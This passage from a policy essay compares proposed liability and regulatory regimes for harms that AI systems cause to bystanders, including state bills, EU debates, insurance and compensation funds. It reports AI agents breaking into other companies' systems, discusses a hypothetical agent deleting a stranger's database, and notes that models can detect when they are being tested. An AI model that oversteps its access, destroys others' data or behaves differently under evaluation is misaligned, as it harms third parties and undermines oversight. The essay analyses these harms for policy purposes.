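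Differences in customers' wealth cause another problem. Customers who can pay for any harm they cause do not want a price that also covers harm caused by customers who cannot. In Hay and Spier's model, makers attract these richer customers by offering products so safe that the extra safety costs more than it is worth. Society is therefore better off holding only users liable if most customers can pay. That condition may hold for agents sold mainly to large companies, but probably not for agents anyone can rent for $20 a month.

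### The Rhode Island and New York bills

Weil's argument is the basis for H 5224, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025). It would make a developer liable "regardless of the degree of care" it took, if five conditions are met:

1. The model is very large. Its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million, or a company spent over $10 million and at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations on fine-tuning such a model (training it further on new data).
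2. The victim is a non-user, a term the bill leaves undefined.
3. The victim suffered harm of a kind that would support an ordinary negligence claim.
4. The model caused the harm through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime if an adult human did it.
5. Neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

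The fourth condition makes the bill less strict than it sounds. The developer's care is irrelevant, but the victim must show that the model's conduct fell below the standard the law sets for a person. Similarly, a haulage company must pay for a driver's carelessness on the job, however well it trained the driver.

The bill therefore doesn't cover the kind of harm in Weil's SUV example. If an AI system drives as carefully as a good human driver and still hits a pedestrian, the developer can defend itself by proving that the system met the human standard of care. A second defence covers failures of ability that would not be wrong in a human, such as overlooking a tumour that no competent doctor would be expected to find.

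Some wrongs, such as fraud, depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. Under the bill, courts would presume that the model had the necessary state of mind if a person acting the same way would have had it, unless the developer shows otherwise. Without this presumption, someone deceived by an agent's fake accounts might have no claim for fraud, because no human meant to deceive them.

The fifth condition is the weakest part of the bill for bystanders. A user can anticipate a risk and still act reasonably, for example because the harm occurs in only one task in a million. The user is then not negligent and the developer is not strictly liable, so the victim may get nothing. As the public hears more about agents breaking into other people's systems, it becomes easier to argue that users could have anticipated such break-ins.

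The condition also works badly when the developer is the user. OpenAI was running its own models when they broke into Hugging Face. If OpenAI could reasonably have anticipated the break-in, the strict rule would not apply and Hugging Face would have to prove negligence, so victims would have a weaker rule to rely on when the harm was more foreseeable.

The sponsors presented H 5224 and a Senate bill, S 358, together in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025). Representative Lauren Carson cited self-driving cars as a reason to act. But H 5224 would not cover a driving system trained with less than the threshold amount of computing power, even if the system hit pedestrians.

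Assembly member Alex Bores introduced A 8833, the New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It closely follows Rhode Island's H 5224 but counts only the company that first trained the model as a developer. Under H 5224, a company that spends enough on fine-tuning can also become a developer. The New York version is simpler for victims, but it could make the original developer pay for behaviour that a later company introduced by accident.

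Neither H 5224 nor A 8833 covers defamation, so neither would help Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer. Nor would the bills make the developer liable to a woman whose neighbour makes a fake nude of her, because the neighbour intended the result. Her claim is against a user who may have no money, which is the kind of claim Hay and Spier had in mind.

### How the 2026 bill could take claims away

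H 8052, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), appears to offer broader protection. It has no size threshold, so it covers small developers and anyone who fine-tunes a model, and it protects users as well as non-users. It also improves the fifth condition, because the developer avoids liability only if the user or an intermediary intended the conduct or caused it through negligence. A user's reasonable awareness of a small risk is no longer enough. The bill still excludes defamation.

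The danger is that a defence to strict liability can also block claims victims could already bring. Under H 5224, meeting the human standard of care defeats only the new strict liability claim, and the victim can still sue for negligence or a defective product. Under H 8052, meeting that standard is an "absolute defense", including against liability "under the common law or existing statutes".

Suppose a delivery robot hits a woman in dark clothes on an unlit path, where no careful human driver would have seen her. The developer knew that a $30 heat sensor would have detected her but left it out. Under existing law, she can argue that the design was defective. Under H 8052, the developer could defeat that claim by showing that the robot did as well as a careful human would have. If her injuries cost $200,000, she might go from having a good case against the developer to having none.

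People often want machines because they can do better than humans, so a developer should not escape liability by showing that its machine did as well as a human would have. That defence would remove much of the legal pressure to add sensors or safeguards that no human has.

The bill would not bar claims under federal law, which a state cannot override, or claims against the deployer. It also has a drafting problem, because its defences refer to "covered models", a term it no longer defines. A legislature could fix the main problem by limiting the defences to the new claim, as H 5224 does.

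### Liability for catastrophes and liability for defects

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, has drafted a bill for state legislatures to adopt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would declare the development, training and release of the most powerful models an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which means any of the following:

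- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage over 12 months

Deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over 12 months across all of a developer's models, so a hundred separate fatal accidents could qualify.

Unlike the state bills, this one does not require the model to have done something that would be wrong if a human did it, and it has no exception for a user's crimes. If a terrorist used a model to build a weapon that killed 200 people, the developer could be liable. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) uses the example of helping to develop a bioweapon. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, a victim could collect full damages from any of them.

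The bill exempts deployers and users from this new liability and cancels contracts that would make them reimburse the developer. It expressly preserves existing claims, so it avoids the problem with H 8052. Its main weakness for bystanders is the threshold. If a developer's models killed 99 people in a year and each death were valued at $10 million, the developer would owe nothing under the bill, but after one more death it could owe $1 billion.

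The federal AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would instead treat AI systems as products under federal law. It would let both users and bystanders sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings, with no minimum model size or number of deaths. Someone harmed by a system with no provable defect would get nothing. A year later, Law360 reported that senators wanted criminal as well as civil liability for the misuse of advanced models.

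| Proposal | Who pays | Who can claim | What triggers liability | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island H 5224 and S 358 | Developers of very large models | Non-users | Conduct that would be wrong in a human and that the user could not have anticipated | Committees held both for further study in February and March 2025 |
| New York A 8833 | Original developers of very large models | Non-users | The same | Sent to an Assembly committee in January 2026 |
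| Rhode Island H 8052 | Anyone who trains or fine-tunes an AI system | Anyone injured | Conduct that would be wrong in a human, without intent or negligence by the user | Introduced in February 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Developers of the most powerful models | Anyone who suffers catastrophic harm | Harm above a threshold | Published as a template in July 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Users and non-users | A defect or inadequate warning | Introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 |

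The dates for the state bills come from FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025) and *SB 358* (2025), BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025), and LegiPlex's *Rhode Island House Bill H8052* (2026). Rhode Island legislators routinely hold bills for further study, and many of those bills go no further.

### One deleted database

Suppose a shop owner tells an AI agent built on a very large model to cut the shop's cloud computing costs. A hosting company has set up its accounts badly, so the agent can also reach a database belonging to a stranger, a self-employed woman who sells sheet music online. The agent sees that nobody has changed the database for a month and deletes it. She pays $30,000 to rebuild it and loses $50,000 in sales.

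Her legal position today is poor because an American court might refuse to compensate the lost sales, and the new EU directive does not cover data used for work.

Under H 5224 or A 8833, she would have a good claim. She is a non-user, the model is large enough, and a careful contractor would have checked who owned the database before deleting it. The shop owner had no reason to expect this from an instruction to save money. She would probably recover the cost of rebuilding the database, but recovering the lost sales might still depend on whether the court treats deleted data as damaged property.

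The claim could fail if the shop owner had clicked past a warning that the agent sometimes deletes the wrong files, because the developer could argue that he should have anticipated the deletion. She would then have to sue the shop owner. If he was at fault but had only $20,000, she would lose the other $60,000. Under Hay and Spier's rule, the developer would pay that $60,000.

H 8052 would help her even if the model were small, and the warning would matter only if the shop owner was negligent in ignoring it. But if the hosting company had mistakenly labelled the database "unused, safe to delete", the developer would have an absolute defence, because a careful human might have deleted it too. She could no longer argue that the agent was defective for keeping no backup, although a backup would have cost almost nothing.

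The Future of Life Institute's bill would not help her, because her loss is far below its $1 billion threshold. One developer's models would have to cause more than 12,500 such losses in a year to pass it, and the lost sales might not count as property damage. If the agent had instead deleted a database that a regional power grid needed to operate, the bill could apply regardless of cost.

Under the AI LEAD Act, she would have to prove a defect, such as the agent's ability to delete files permanently without asking. The Act counts financial injury as harm, so she could also claim for the lost sales.

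All of these claims require her to find out whose agent deleted the database. The hosting company's records might show that the agent was using the shop owner's account.

### Can developers control what happens downstream?

The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025), which opposed H 5224, argues that whoever controls a stage of an AI system's life cycle should be responsible for that stage. It says a model's original developer has "little to no visibility or control" over how a deployer uses the model. A hospital, for instance, knows much more than the developer about its patients and how its doctors work.

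This is a good reason to hold careless deployers liable, and H 5224 doesn't affect those claims. But the bill applies only when neither the user nor the intermediary could have anticipated the conduct, so the deployer's better knowledge did not help. The developer trained the model and is usually the only one of the three that can change how it behaves for everyone.

Developers that host their models can also see more of how customers use them than the coalition suggests. Anthropic, for example, could search 481 million transcripts for break-ins after the fact. A developer may not know enough about each customer to prevent every harm, but it can set a price that covers the average cost of those harms.

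TechNet (2026), a trade association for technology companies that also signed the coalition's letter, objects to H 8052 partly because it believes liability regardless of care removes the incentive to invest in safety. That is wrong whenever the developer can afford to pay for the harm it causes, because a safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents saves the developer money. The argument is stronger for a small company that one large claim would bankrupt, because it would pay nothing for any further harm.

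TechNet also objects that it is hard to trace an injury to a development decision. Under the bill, the victim only has to link the injury to the system's conduct, not to a development decision. Negligence, which TechNet prefers, is harder to prove in this respect because the victim has to identify a careless decision inside the company.

The comparison with humans is a more serious problem. TechNet points out that not everything a general-purpose model does has an established human standard. A court can easily ask what a careful contractor would do before deleting a database, but it is much less clear how a careful human would download ten million web pages in an hour.

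### Is AI an abnormally dangerous activity?

TechNet says strict liability is appropriate for inherently dangerous activities, not general-purpose technology. Traditional examples are blasting with dynamite and handling nuclear waste, where a serious risk remains even if everyone is careful.

Porcaro (2026) replies in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI fits this description. Developers themselves say that models are getting better at breaking into computers and that safeguards are imperfect. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from deciding what counts as reasonable care in a field that changes every few months.

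Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical harm, while most damage by AI agents so far has been to data. American courts also usually exclude activities in common use, such as ordinary driving. Using AI is now very common, but only a few companies train the largest models. The Future of Life Institute's bill addresses this by declaring it dangerous to develop and release such models, rather than to use them.

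The state bills need not meet this test because they apply only when a model does something that would be wrong if a human did it. This makes them more like an employer's liability for careless staff than strict liability for using dynamite.

### Are harms to strangers too rare to matter?

Critics also argue that advocates of AI liability pay too much attention to non-users. Most commercial disputes over AI will arise between developers and their customers, who can divide the risk in a contract. The contract can also require one of them to compensate non-users. On this view, new liability would mostly enrich lawyers, and courts would gradually extend a rule meant for disasters to ordinary business losses.

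The evidence on how many victims are non-users is mixed, but it does not support ignoring them. Li and colleagues found that most victims in their sample of generative AI incidents had not interacted with the system. The sample came largely from public reports, so it may overstate the share of non-users. Even if non-users were only a tenth of all victims, they would still need liability most, because they have no contract with the developer and cannot negotiate one.

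Legal costs are a stronger objection to strict liability when the harm is small. If a typical lawsuit costs $50,000, a rule that entitles website owners to $500 for excess bandwidth will lead to few payments. Hay and Spier warn that holding makers liable is worthwhile only if the uncompensated harm is large enough to justify the cost of litigation. The argument for strict liability is much stronger for an $80,000 loss, especially if the victim does not have to pay experts to explain what the developer did wrong.

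### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download, run and modify it. TechNet warns that H 8052 would discourage such releases, because a developer could have to pay for harm caused by a copy it didn't know about. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, mentions the same risk. Kahn adds that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' businesses, presumably because a company that has to pay for the harm a product causes will want to control it.

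Suppose 100,000 people download a model and cause strangers an average of $5 in harm each. Under strict liability, a developer that sold access could add $5 to the price, but one that gave the model away would owe $500,000 and receive nothing. It might stop releasing models even if they were worth much more than $500,000 to users, because it cannot collect that benefit. Strict liability could therefore prevent releases that are good for society.

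Exempting open-weight developers completely would be unfair to the strangers, who would bear the $500,000. It would also let a developer escape liability by publishing the weights of a model that was too dangerous to host.

The Future of Life Institute's bill is a partial compromise. It would make a frontier developer that publishes a model liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, and only for five years after release. A similar limit could work for smaller harms. For example, the developer could be liable only for dangerous behaviour that it could have found by testing before release. That would be a form of negligence liability, but it seems to fit better when the developer can act only once. It would not reach developers abroad who ignore American judgments.

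### The European debate

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have helped victims who sued for fault under national law, but it would not have made developers strictly liable. It would have given victims access to evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Companies could have used the directive too, so the sheet music seller could have relied on it even if she had incorporated her business.

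The Commission says it withdrew the directive because national governments did not want it. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament on 22 October 2026 that there was "a big reluctance by the Council", which represents those governments, and no prospect of an early agreement. Stanciuc describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive, and both explanations could be true.

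The same debate divided the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist from Malta, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive to be reinstated. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI with a phone charger that explodes and said AI makers should be liable like other manufacturers. She wants a new law that also covers development and testing. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

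Kokalari's answer does not deal with compensation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act. Soares summarises Benifei's argument as being that fines can punish a company without giving its victims anything. But van Sparrentak's example is also weaker than it sounds, because from 9 December 2026 EU law will treat software like a phone charger if a defect injures someone. The dispute is about losses that the product liability directive leaves out, such as a company's deleted data, and about harm caused by systems that are still being tested.

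Positions do not follow party lines completely. Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed an international inspection regime with mandatory testing and liability requirements. Bringing back the 2022 text would help victims prove fault, but a careful developer would still not be liable to bystanders. Lawmakers who want the result Weil argues for would need a different law.

Some support for more liability has come from the industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to a Politico report that Stanciuc cites. He raised the idea after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Stanciuc does not report whether Altman meant strict liability or who could bring claims. A framework limited to cyberattacks would leave out most of the harms that bystanders suffer from AI.

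In its policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, hosts, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. That could prevent some break-ins, but a duty to secure a system is different from a duty to pay the people it harms. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

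## Which instrument suits which harm?

Lawsuits are a good way to protect pedestrians from robotaxis and a poor way to protect website owners from crawlers. A pedestrian can see whose car hit her, and a serious injury justifies the cost of going to court. The website owner may not know who ran the crawler, and may have lost only a few hundred dollars.

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, turned this kind of comparison into four considerations for choosing between the two systems:

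1. Who knows more about the risk? If the company does, liability works better, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company. If the regulator does, it can simply require the right precaution.
2. Can the injurer pay? A company with 1 million in assets has no more reason to fear a claim for 100 million than a claim for 1 million.
3. Would the injurer face a lawsuit at all? Victims may not know who harmed them, or may have lost too little to sue.
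4. What does each system cost to run? Courts cost money only when someone sues, while a regulator has to check careful companies as well as careless ones.

Shavell concluded that liability should mainly control ordinary accidents, and that regulation should directly limit serious hazards to health and the environment.

### Why liability is weaker for strangers

The injurer's ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit matter most when the victims are strangers, because a customer knows who sold the product and can ask for proof of insurance or buy from someone else.

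In the earlier example, each unit of a product causes bystanders an expected 100 in injuries, and a design change costing 30 per unit would cut this to 20. If only a quarter of victims sue, and the maker can pay only half of what it owes them, it expects to pay 12.50 per unit without the change and 2.50 with it. The change would save the maker 10 but cost 30, so the maker leaves it out.

If only one in four victims sues, courts could multiply each award by four to make up for the rest. But that does nothing if the maker cannot pay even the original award.

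### Six harms

| Harm | Who knows more? | Can the injurer pay? | Would the victim sue? | Cheaper system to run | Main instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi injuries | The operator | Usually | Yes, if the injury is serious | Liability | Liability |
| Sexualised images | A regulator can test for them | Users and small app makers often can't | Seldom | Regulation | Performance standard |
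| False statements about people | The victim | Large developers can | Only after seeing the statement | Complaints procedure | Liability after a complaint |
| Agents damaging outsiders' systems | The developer | Developers usually can, users often can't | Only after tracing the agent | Depends on the loss | Strict liability and a performance standard |
| Small burdens on many people | Either can measure them | Usually | No | Regulation | Required precautions |
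| Mass catastrophe | The developer, but not enough | No | Too late to matter | Regulation | Approval before release |

Robotaxi operators know their software far better than any regulator does, and people harmed by a robotaxi can identify its operator. Liability should therefore be the main instrument, supported by mandatory crash and mileage reports and a limit on the size of a new operator's first fleet. European regulators would go further and rely mainly on approval. They disagree with the Americans partly about how much an authority can learn before the cars carry passengers.

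Liability fails for sexualised images because the user is often anonymous and the app maker may be a tiny company abroad. A regulator can already test how easily a product undresses people in images, and one test covers every picture the product might make. Critics would object that a standard based on such tests restricts lawful expression or does little about downloaded models. The second objection is stronger, and criminal law against users will have to cover part of that gap.

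No regulator can check what is true about every private person, but the person concerned usually can. A developer should therefore have to pay if it fails to correct a serious falsehood soon after a complaint. This takes little effort on either side. It doesn't help people who never see what a chatbot says about them, and privacy campaigners would probably want liability from the first false answer. Free-speech lawyers might fear that developers will block every name that attracts a complaint, as OpenAI did with Brian Hood's.

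Harms from AI agents call for both strict liability and a performance standard, because each covers a weakness in the other. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to use what it knows, including its logs, to prevent harm, but it works only when victims can trace the agent. A performance standard protects victims who can't, but only against the harms it tests for. TechNet and other industry groups would reject strict liability, and some evaluators would doubt the standard because models can detect when they are being tested.

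Small burdens on websites are seldom worth a lawsuit, so simple rules would work better. Operators should identify their crawlers, limit their speed and comply with requests to stay away, and a regulator should fine those that don't. Some economists would prefer to let websites charge crawler operators for access, which is a form of the bargaining that Coase described. That could work when operators identify their crawlers, but those that disguise them would evade the charges as well as the rules.

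The case for requiring approval before release to prevent catastrophes is that developers could not pay for the damage. It does not depend on regulators understanding the danger well. Weil would rely more on punitive damages for near misses, and others would say that an authority cannot usefully approve products whose danger it cannot measure.

The test for approval also affects how well bystanders are protected. The *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026), a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would make the largest developers hire licensed outside verifiers to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model worth $10 billion to its users could pass this test while imposing $9 billion of expected harm on everyone else. The bill does not require approval before release, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a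 model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days.

### Using both

Shavell (1983) argues in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that it is generally best to combine regulation and liability, because regulation works less well when the regulator lacks knowledge, and liability works less well when injurers escape lawsuits or cannot pay.

Suppose a regulator requires every agent to have a safeguard that costs 30, which is right for a typical agent. One developer sells mainly to hospitals, where a further safeguard costing 50 would prevent 200 of harm to patients and other outsiders. The developer knows this, but the regulator doesn't. The developer has a reason to add the second safeguard if victims can sue, but not if meeting the standard protects it from lawsuits.

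The instruments can also strengthen each other. If a product breaks a clear safety standard, its victims can prove a defect more easily under the EU's new product liability directive.

### Should meeting the standard excuse the maker?

American law varies by product. Meeting a federal safety standard "does not exempt" a carmaker from liability at common law, the law judges develop case by case, which includes negligence. In May 2026 Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, proposed to reverse this. The House Transportation Committee's *Amendment Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida* (2026) would exempt makers from liability for failing to exceed a standard, so that lawsuits could not "supplant" the regulator's rules.

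The change could hurt pedestrians. If NHTSA also finished its bonnet standard, a pedestrian with a brain injury could no longer argue that the bonnet should have been softer than the standard required, even though a bonnet that barely passes can still cause a severe brain injury.

Some claims fail even under the present rule. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court barred a lawsuit over a missing airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several restraint systems.

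Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval of a prescription drug's label protects the maker from lawsuits over a warning mainly when the maker could not have changed that warning. The maker of a brand-name drug can strengthen a warning without waiting for the FDA's permission, so in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court let a musician who had lost part of her arm keep her award. Makers of generic drugs have to copy the brand-name label, and in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) the Court barred similar claims against them. By this reasoning, approval should seldom excuse an AI developer that hosts its own model, because the developer can change the model at any time.

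Makers of high-risk medical devices get the most protection from liability. The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* explains that under *Riegel v. Medtronic*, federal law bars most product liability claims over devices that passed the FDA's full safety review. Makers do not get this immunity for devices that the FDA found "substantially equivalent" to existing ones.

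The article summarises Sharkey's argument that lawsuits give regulators information. When the FDA approves a drug or device, nobody knows all its risks, and a lawsuit can force the maker to disclose what it has learned since. Sharkey would have courts let a claim go ahead if it raises a risk that the agency did not consider.

Lawsuits suit AI well because they can reveal harms to bystanders that tests of agents miss, and every test will miss some. But lawsuits reveal less when the parties settle early, as they did in *Garcia*, and victims who never learn of the harm don't sue.

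Sharkey's rule is also a problem for risks that the regulator did consider. Suppose a regulator lets an image generator be sold if no more than 1% of testers can get it to make fake nude images of real people. The generator meets that limit, but a user still makes one of a colleague. The regulator has accepted that some images will get through, because stopping them all would cost too much. That does not mean the colleague should bear the loss. Meeting the standard should count as strong evidence that the developer took reasonable care, and should normally rule out punitive damages, but it should not block a strict liability claim for compensation.

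### Federal pre-emption

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. Most American injury claims rest on state law, so a broad federal AI statute could remove bystanders' claims without replacing them.

No such statute exists yet. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the main attempts over the past year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement. The order, signed in December 2025, required the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), 11 AI bills in Congress had cleared committee by mid-September,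 but none had reached the House floor.

A federal ban on state AI regulation could also block lawsuits over harm to non-users, depending on its wording. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI, but the Senate removed it. According to a Senate Commerce Committee document, the ban would have blocked wrongful-death claims, including those over a pedestrian killed by an autonomous vehicle, because courts treat common-law claims as a form of regulation.

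Later proposals are narrower. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft that would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not generally applicable laws or rules that apply after deployment. The draft would also have preserved common-law remedies, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

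The FRONTIER Act, the successor to that draft, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It preserves "generally applicable laws" that do not target AI developers, so ordinary negligence and product liability claims should survive, although the bill does not name the common law. Rhode Island's strict liability bills do target AI developers, but they would probably survive too because they concern compensation rather than any of the three areas.

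Bystanders could lose more from the provision on incident reports. The Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the provision is aimed at the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. But the bill's definition covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", which could include an AI agent's break-in at a small company. The federal reporting duty covers only much more serious incidents. A state might therefore be unable to require developers to report ordinary break-ins, even though no federal agency would collect those reports.

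The bill would also protect the licensed verifiers. If a catastrophe followed a careless assessment, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious physical injury, and only if they could prove wilful misconduct. They could still sue the developer, but the verifier would have less reason to be thorough.

Trahan's 19 November proposal for "floor preemption" would help. Federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place, Broadband Breakfast explains. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves the proposal's chances there.

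A Senate draft by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, shows how easily a bill can leave out non-users. The Office of Senator Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes a duty on developers to prevent foreseeable "harm to users". A pedestrian or a woman depicted in a fake nude would have to rely on other law. Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* quotes a clause in the draft that preserves generally applicable law, "such as a body of common law".

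Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* for a single federal statute because differing state rules are costly and confusing. That is a good reason to have one test for image generators instead of 50, but a weaker reason to abolish injury claims, since national companies already face different liability rules in each state.

### When do insurers reduce harm?

Insurance can make a company safer, because an insurer that must pay for accidents can demand precautions and charge risky customers more. But it also creates moral hazard, where the company takes less care because someone else will pay. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though the company did not fund the research.

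Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $50 billion disaster. A safeguard costing $20 million a year would halve that chance, preventing $25 million of expected harm a year. Without insurance, the developer can lose only its $10 billion, so the safeguard would reduce its expected losses by just $5 million a year, and the developer doesn't buy it. If the law requires the developer to insure the full $50 billion, and the insurer charges the expected cost, the safeguard cuts the annual premium from $50 million to $25 million, so the developer buys it.

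If the insurer cannot tell whether the safeguard works, it charges $50 million with or without it, and the developer again declines to buy it. The developer would even reject a $4 million version that it would have bought without insurance, and in that case insurance makes the public less safe.

Trout expects insurers to add little for small risks and product accidents, where market pressure already encourages care, and most for catastrophes, where it does not. The paper recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks and a specialised insurer, ideally one that the main AI developers own jointly. Joint ownership would give each developer a reason to watch the others. But the insurer would still have difficulty pricing a disaster that has never happened, and its owners might agree to be lenient with one another.

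Ordinary insurers, however, have begun to move away from covering harm from AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. One of them removes cover for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some invasions of privacy, harms that AI often does to bystanders. Without cover, a large deployer may become more careful because it has to pay claims itself, but a small one may be unable to pay, leaving the victim with nothing.

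### Compensation without a culprit

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes the American nuclear industry share the cost of accidents too large for one company to cover. The operator of each large nuclear site must carry $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, at no more than about $25 million a year. With some 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions total about $16.3 billion. After a serious release of radiation, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove fault.

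Because nuclear operators share the bill for an accident, each has a reason to care about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up an institute that inspects and rates every plant. But the Act caps the industry's liability, and victims depend on Congress for any compensation beyond the cap. The operator of Japan's Fukushima plant has paid several times the American cap in compensation.

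An AI version would have far fewer contributors. If five frontier developers each owed up to $5 billion, the pool would hold at most $25 billion, or 2.5% of the cost of a $1 trillion disaster. That could cover a serious accident but not the extreme cases that worry many AI researchers.

For smaller harms caused by agents whose owner nobody can find, a better model is the fund for victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau pays these victims with money from a levy on motor insurers, and EU law requires every member state to have a similar body. Careful drivers pay a little more so that a pedestrian is compensated even if the driver fled.

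In the earlier example, agents perform 10 million tasks a day and cause ten serious harms a day, or 3,650 a year. If half of these harms cannot be traced and each victim loses $20,000 on average, a fund to compensate the victims of untraced harms would need $36.5 million a year, which a levy of one cent per task would raise. The levy could be lower for agents that sign their requests, since their victims seldom need the fund.

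Fraud would be a bigger problem for the fund than cost. EU law lets countries limit claims for property damage by unidentified vehicles, because drivers can blame a stranger for damage they caused themselves. Agents mostly damage data, so the same restriction would exclude nearly everyone the fund was meant to help. The fund would have to examine server logs instead, and these may not show whether the intruder was an agent or a human. It might be simpler to compensate small victims of any untraced break-in, although AI companies would then object to paying for damage done by human hackers.
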